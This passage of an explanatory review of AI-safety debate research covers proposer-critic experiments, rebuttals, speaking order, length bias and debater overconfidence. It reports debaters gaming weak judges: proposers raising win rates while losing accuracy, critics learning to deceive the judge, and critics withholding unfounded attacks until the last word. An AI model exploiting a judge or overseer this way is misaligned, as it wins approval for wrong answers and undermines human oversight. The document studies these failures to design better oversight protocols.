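The real trees contained 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 speeches and cost around $500 per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the speeches. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, which answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. To avoid the luck of a single draw, Arcadia calculated how often each solution would win if the proposer drew n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the best. For a pool of N solutions, the one ranked r from the bottom wins with probability

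(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, this method picks the top-scoring solution only 18% of the time, so it applies much less pressure than always picking that solution. It still led to judge hacking. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy.

### Rebuttals in code, puzzles and proofs

The tests covered 28 questions from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of the kind of grid puzzles Elasky and colleagues used; and miniF2F-Lean, in which the proposer writes computer-checkable proofs in the Lean language. Adding a critic generally raised proposer accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised it further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but lowered it on miniF2F-Lean, where the proposer also won more often.

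The drop on Lean proofs would be expected if rebuttals were persuading the judge to accept proofs that don't work. The researchers don't explain the drop, but a likely reason is that the judge couldn't run Lean. If a critic says that a proof relies on a lemma missing from the library, and the proposer insists that the lemma exists, a judge without the library can't tell who is right. Rebuttal also narrows a dispute over a program's output on a small input, but the judge can in principle settle that dispute by tracing the program.

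More speeches also mean more computation, which a model might use just as well to write a better initial solution. Arcadia therefore gave proposers a thinking budget equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better than the extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but it did worse on miniF2F-Lean.

That control shows whether the extra computation was worthwhile, but not whether the replies caused the gain. Without a critic, each solution's score came from a single reading by the judge. Scores were averaged over 50 debates with a critic and over 1,000 with rebuttals, and averaging alone makes scores more reliable. In a follow-up analysis, Arcadia found that averaging over ordinary critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging ones had almost none, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A fairer test of the rebuttal would give the judge the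 same number of readings in every format.

The judge's weakness doesn't fully explain the benefit either. Arcadia repeated the LiveCodeBench test with a judge that reasoned before answering and gave eight verdicts on each transcript. Accuracy rose when the judge saw only the solution but changed little in the other conditions. If rebuttals helped only judges that can't reason on their own, as Kenton and colleagues' results might suggest, the benefit should have shrunk more.

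These samples are small, with ten questions from LiveCodeBench and 18 from the other two sources combined. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in at most 60% of attempts, then repeated the comparison on 30 randomly chosen questions that it solved in some attempts but not others. The general pattern held, with a larger benefit from rebuttals on ARC-AGI-1. Results were also broadly similar with other debaters and judges. Even so, Arcadia warns against drawing broad conclusions from so few questions and tasks.

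### Does the critic need to learn too?

Optimising the critic or the rebuttals made almost no difference to Arcadia's overall results. An ordinary critic told to argue that the solution was wrong did about as well as one that selected its most damaging critiques. The estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit, and the effect varied by question. Selection helped on five of the ten programming questions because the better critiques contained a worked counterexample, and it hurt on one other because even the best critique had none.

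One of the helpful critiques contains an arithmetic error. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The program uses a formula that fits the one example provided. In a weak critique, the critic tests a centre with two neighbours, calculates an answer of 6 and concludes that the formula happens to be right. The judge gives the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tests the same network and says that the answer is 4, not 6, and the judge's estimate drops to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour, one to return, and three on average to find the other. The second critic was right that the formula fails but wrong about the correct value, and this error did not affect the judge's verdict.

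Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that stayed fixed while Alice trained did no better than having no critic at all, so they consider it essential to train both together. The two results are compatible if the amount of optimisation matters. Best-of-N can only choose among solutions the model already writes, and a fixed critic may handle all of those. Over a long training run, the proposer can develop new kinds of answer, including ones that exploit the critic's weaknesses. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together make one larger fixed judge, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge.

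Kenton and colleagues found that the critic, Bob, learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to persuade. If so, another speech from Bob won't help much, however well he understands the mathematics.

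Few other training results can help settle the disagreement. Arnesen and colleagues had earlier trained debaters and found no benefit from a second turn, but they used a small model on reading-comprehension questions. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent training on easier mathematics problems, in which the proposer's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to deceive the judge. In an October 2026 review of this work, Carro and colleagues regard judge exploitation as an open problem.

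All the proposer-critic experiments used tasks whose answers a computer could check, because otherwise nobody could have measured whether proposers were improving. But developers would most want debate training for work that a computer can't check, such as open-ended research. Rebuttals may be less reliable there if the judge often has to take one side's word for a disputed fact, as with the Lean proofs.

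## Speaking order, the last word and length

When Kenton and colleagues added a rebuttal to their debates, the last word went from Bob, the critic (AB), to Alice, the proposer (ABA). The rebuttal also gave the judge more of Alice's text to read, and it often repeated her main claim. Any of these changes could alter a verdict even if the rebuttal answered none of Bob's points, and comparing AB with ABA can't separate their effects.

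### What a critic can do with the last word

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, discusses an experiment from MATS, a research training programme, in which critics learned to exploit the last word. The debaters were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained the debaters on competition mathematics under two protocols. In the shorter one, a proposer gave a solution and a critic gave a critique. The longer one added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both.

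Under both protocols, the proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended up higher than when the judge heard only the proposer, but lower than when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' model, all these methods did about equally well, probably because this judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. The ranking is weak evidence because the researchers ran each method only once and had put more work into the debate prompts than the proposer-only prompts.

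In the four-speech debates, the weak judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, even as the proposer improved, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Critics had learned to win with harsh, unfounded attacks. Some accepted the solution in their first speech and attacked it only in their last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

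An invented example shows how both trends can occur together. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge approves 72 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, so 86 of its verdicts are correct. Later it approves 32 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones, so only 51 verdicts are correct. But the judge is then approving 40% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, so the proposer still has good reason to be right.

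The longer protocol added two speeches, and the damage came from the critic's closing speech, so comparing the two protocols only by judge accuracy might make rebuttals seem harmful. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did best under ABA, but part of the benefit may have come from taking the last word away from a critic who was bluffing. Taking the last word away from the critic may have done harm in Arcadia's tests on Lean proofs, where rebuttals lowered proposer accuracy.

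### Remedies for the last word

One possible remedy is to penalise the critic when the proposer shows that an attack was baseless. But the proposer needs another speech to show this, and that speech becomes the last word. The judge also has to decide who is right about the attack, and may well fail to penalise a baseless attack that seemed convincing. If the judge believes a baseless complaint from the proposer, an honest critic will be penalised.

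Simultaneous final statements avoid this problem because neither side can tailor an attack to a speech the opponent has already finished. But Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater, points out in a comment on the post that one speech still comes last on the page, and both sides can still save their best attack for the end. Elasky would therefore require each side to set out its full case at the start and later raise only points that respond to something new.

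American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and universities, already has a similar rule. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in the last four speeches. The side proposing a change speaks first and last, but in the school version it has only five minutes to answer 13 minutes of opposing speeches.

A ban on new arguments is easier for a weak judge to apply than a penalty for bad ones, because the judge only has to check whether a point appeared earlier, not whether it is true. But the ban would also stop an honest critic from raising a real bug found on a second look, as the critic did in the tree-building debate. For debates that narrow to a single sub-claim, Elasky suggests an alternative proposed by Barnes and Christiano, in which either debater can give up some reward for another round. A proposer could then use the extra round to answer a baseless last-minute attack.

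### Does the second speaker have an advantage?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested how speaking order affects a model judge. Four models debated 145 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. For each of the six pairs of models, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged 290 sequential debates of three rounds. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates, the share expected if order made no difference.

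The second speaker has the last word and an extra chance to reply. Over three rounds, it can answer three speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two. Either advantage could explain the result.

But the first speaker also chose which side to defend, and this may have put it at a disadvantage. Before choosing, it read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and it often picked the side that this imaginary judge would favour. The real judge had no such views and tended to give the same verdict on a question whichever model argued each side, so first speakers may often have picked the side that it found weaker. Carro and colleagues repeated each debate with the other model opening, and argue that this rules out such effects. However, the new opener also chose a side, and if it made the same choice, the first speaker defended that side both times. The simultaneous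 debates, in which each model argued both sides of the same questions, could settle this by showing how often the judge rejected the sides that first speakers had chosen.

Other evidence also shows that order matters, but the direction of the effect varies. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people favoured the side that spoke first. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In 72 judgments of debates that were not designed to exploit their biases, the figures were 75% and 32%, so people chose the first speaker about 70% of the time but the true side only slightly more than half the time.

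To correct for the effect of speaking order, an experimenter has to let each side speak last equally often, and the side with the right answer has to speak last as often as the side with the wrong one. An experimenter can't correct for the effect by assuming that the last speaker has the advantage.

### Swapped transcripts and late replies

Speaking order is easy to balance in simultaneous rounds because neither speech in a round depends on the other. The experimenter can print either one first and ask the judge for a verdict on each version. Khan and colleagues did this for their model judges. Carro and colleagues also used simultaneous rounds and swapped speeches in their 2026 study, because of their earlier result on sequential debate.

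Swapping the order keeps a judge's bias from inflating the measured accuracy or favouring one debater, but it doesn't make the judge any better. A judge who always believes whoever comes first will be right about one version and wrong about the other, and so score 50%. Khan and colleagues found the strongest bias in GPT-3.5-Turbo, but even GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap, with over 98% confidence both times.

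The order in which speeches are read can matter even when they are made simultaneously. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied debates without a judge. Placing the models with correct answers last raised the group's accuracy on logic problems, by 22.8% for one small model. An experimenter who doesn't know the answers can't arrange speeches that way, but can average the results over both orders.

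In a sequential debate, the experimenter can't swap the order of the two statements, because the reply would then come before the claim it answers. The experimenter can hold another debate with the other side opening, but the speeches will be different, and one debate may turn out better than the other for reasons unrelated to speaking order.

Simultaneous rounds delay every reply by one round. If Maren's two advocates write at the same time, the judge reads about the captain's watch in round one and gets the explanation only in round two. Any answer to that explanation has to wait for round three, and neither advocate can answer what the other writes in that round.

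Simultaneous speaking reduces how far a dispute can narrow. Three simultaneous rounds contain six speeches, but the longest chain has only two replies, an objection to an opening claim and a response to that objection. When debaters take turns, six speeches allow a chain of five replies. A null result from three simultaneous rounds therefore provides little evidence about disputes that need four or five replies. However, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found little difference between the two formats on easy mathematics problems.

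### Longer speeches and more speeches

While trying to improve their debaters, Khan and colleagues found that a model won more debates when it revised its arguments after criticism, but the revised arguments were also longer. To find out how much length mattered, they held a tournament on 291 questions in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, tended to prefer the longer ones. The hurried human readers in Parrish and colleagues' study had shown a similar preference.

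Newer judges vary in how much they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers, one a padded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference and positive scores favour the padded answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually preferred it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used a different test and found almost no preference for length in any of 21 judges, but warns against assuming that this holds for other tasks. Experimenters should therefore measure their own judge's preference on debates.

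If both sides write speeches of equal length, a judge's preference for longer speeches favours neither. Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words per speech and accepted between 70 and 150. Equal space is harder to arrange in a proposer-critic debate, because ABA gives Alice two speeches and Bob one. Kenton and colleagues capped the length of critiques and rebuttals, which limits this imbalance but doesn't remove it. Arcadia's control for extra thinking equalised the computation but not how much the judge read.

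Khan and colleagues also limited every transcript to 900 words, with up to 150 per speech in debate and 300 in consultancy. This makes debate and consultancy comparable in length, but not one round of debate and three. At 150 words per speech, one round of debate can contain up to 300 words and six rounds up to 1,800. Khan and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the transcript limit when they varied the number of rounds.

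An experimenter can hold constant either the length of each speech or the total length of the debate, and the two choices can lead to opposite conclusions. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Format | Words per speech | Words in total | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round, short speeches | 150 | 300 | 70% |
| Three rounds | 150 | 900 | 74% |
| One round, long speeches | 450 | 900 | 76% |

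With the length of each speech held constant, judges were four points more accurate after three rounds than after one, so a judge with time to spare should ask for three. But a judge who has time for exactly 900 words would do better with two long openings. Neither comparison isolates the effect of replying, because the extra rounds in the first also give the judge more evidence, and the replies in the second replace part of the opening case. A tie in the second would therefore mean that the replies helped the judge as much as the words they replaced.

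More rounds also mean more repetition, even at the same total length. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rated claims as truer when it had seen them before. The effect varies among newer models. A judge with this weakness might believe a false claim more firmly after reading it in three speeches than in one. Equal word limits don't prevent this, because one debater may use the words to present new evidence while the other repeats the same claim.

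### Debaters grow more confident

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 three-round policy debates. After each speech, the models privately stated how likely they thought they were to win. Their average estimate rose from 72.9% after the openings to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. Since exactly one side wins each debate, the average should have stayed at 50%. By the end, both sides put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates.

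The increase also occurred when models debated copies of themselves. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. In a separate test, asking debaters to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise to about three percentage points.

Prasad and Nguyen also tried four rounds by adding a second rebuttal. In 28 debates, confidence rose from 49.7% to 58.6%, about the same increase as over three rounds. However, only five of the ten models could follow the format reliably, and these five started with lower confidence. The test therefore shows that confidence can keep rising in a longer debate, but not how much the extra round contributes.

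The judges never saw these estimates, and Prasad and Nguyen didn't measure whether the later speeches sounded more confident. If the speeches did sound more confident, a judge who trusts a confident tone would find both sides more convincing as the debate went on, but would have no better reason to choose between them. Overconfidence might also make debaters less willing to concede a point.

### A clean test of rebuttal

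Testing what a rebuttal contributes requires a control that differs from debate only in removing the chance to respond. Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy came close, but they trained the consultants separately from the debaters, so the quality of the speeches may have differed too.

A cleaner test would have one pair of debaters write 150-word openings simultaneously, knowing that a second speech will follow. The experimenter would then continue the debate in two ways. In the first version, each debater reads the opponent's opening and writes a 150-word reply. In the second, the same debaters each write another 150 words supporting their own answers without seeing the opponent's opening. Both versions have the same limit on quotations.

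The judge reads the same openings and the same number of words in both versions. The correct side speaks last in half the transcripts and first in the other half, and every speech appears in both positions. Both versions include a second speech from each side, so debaters have the same opportunity to repeat themselves. No human judge should see the same question twice, and a model judge should read each transcript with no memory of earlier ones.

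Judges should also know which version they are reading. Otherwise, a judge might assume that a debater who didn't answer an accusation had no answer, when the debater had never seen the accusation. That would make the control look worse than it is and exaggerate the value of replying.

For proposer-critic debates, the experimenter could compare ordinary ABA with a version in which Alice writes her second speech without reading Bob's critique. In both versions, Alice speaks last and uses the same number of words. If the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did equally well with either version, the benefit of ABA came from Alice speaking again, not from her answering Bob. The experimenter should then repeat the comparison with a closing speech from Bob added to both versions, since a rebuttal may help only when the critic can't attack it afterwards.

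If replying changed 15% of the verdicts in such a test, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 1.96 × √(0.15 / n), where n is the number of questions. A margin of two percentage points would require about 1,440 questions, more than three times as many as Khan and colleagues used to compare different numbers of rounds. The hard half of QuALITY has enough questions for this.
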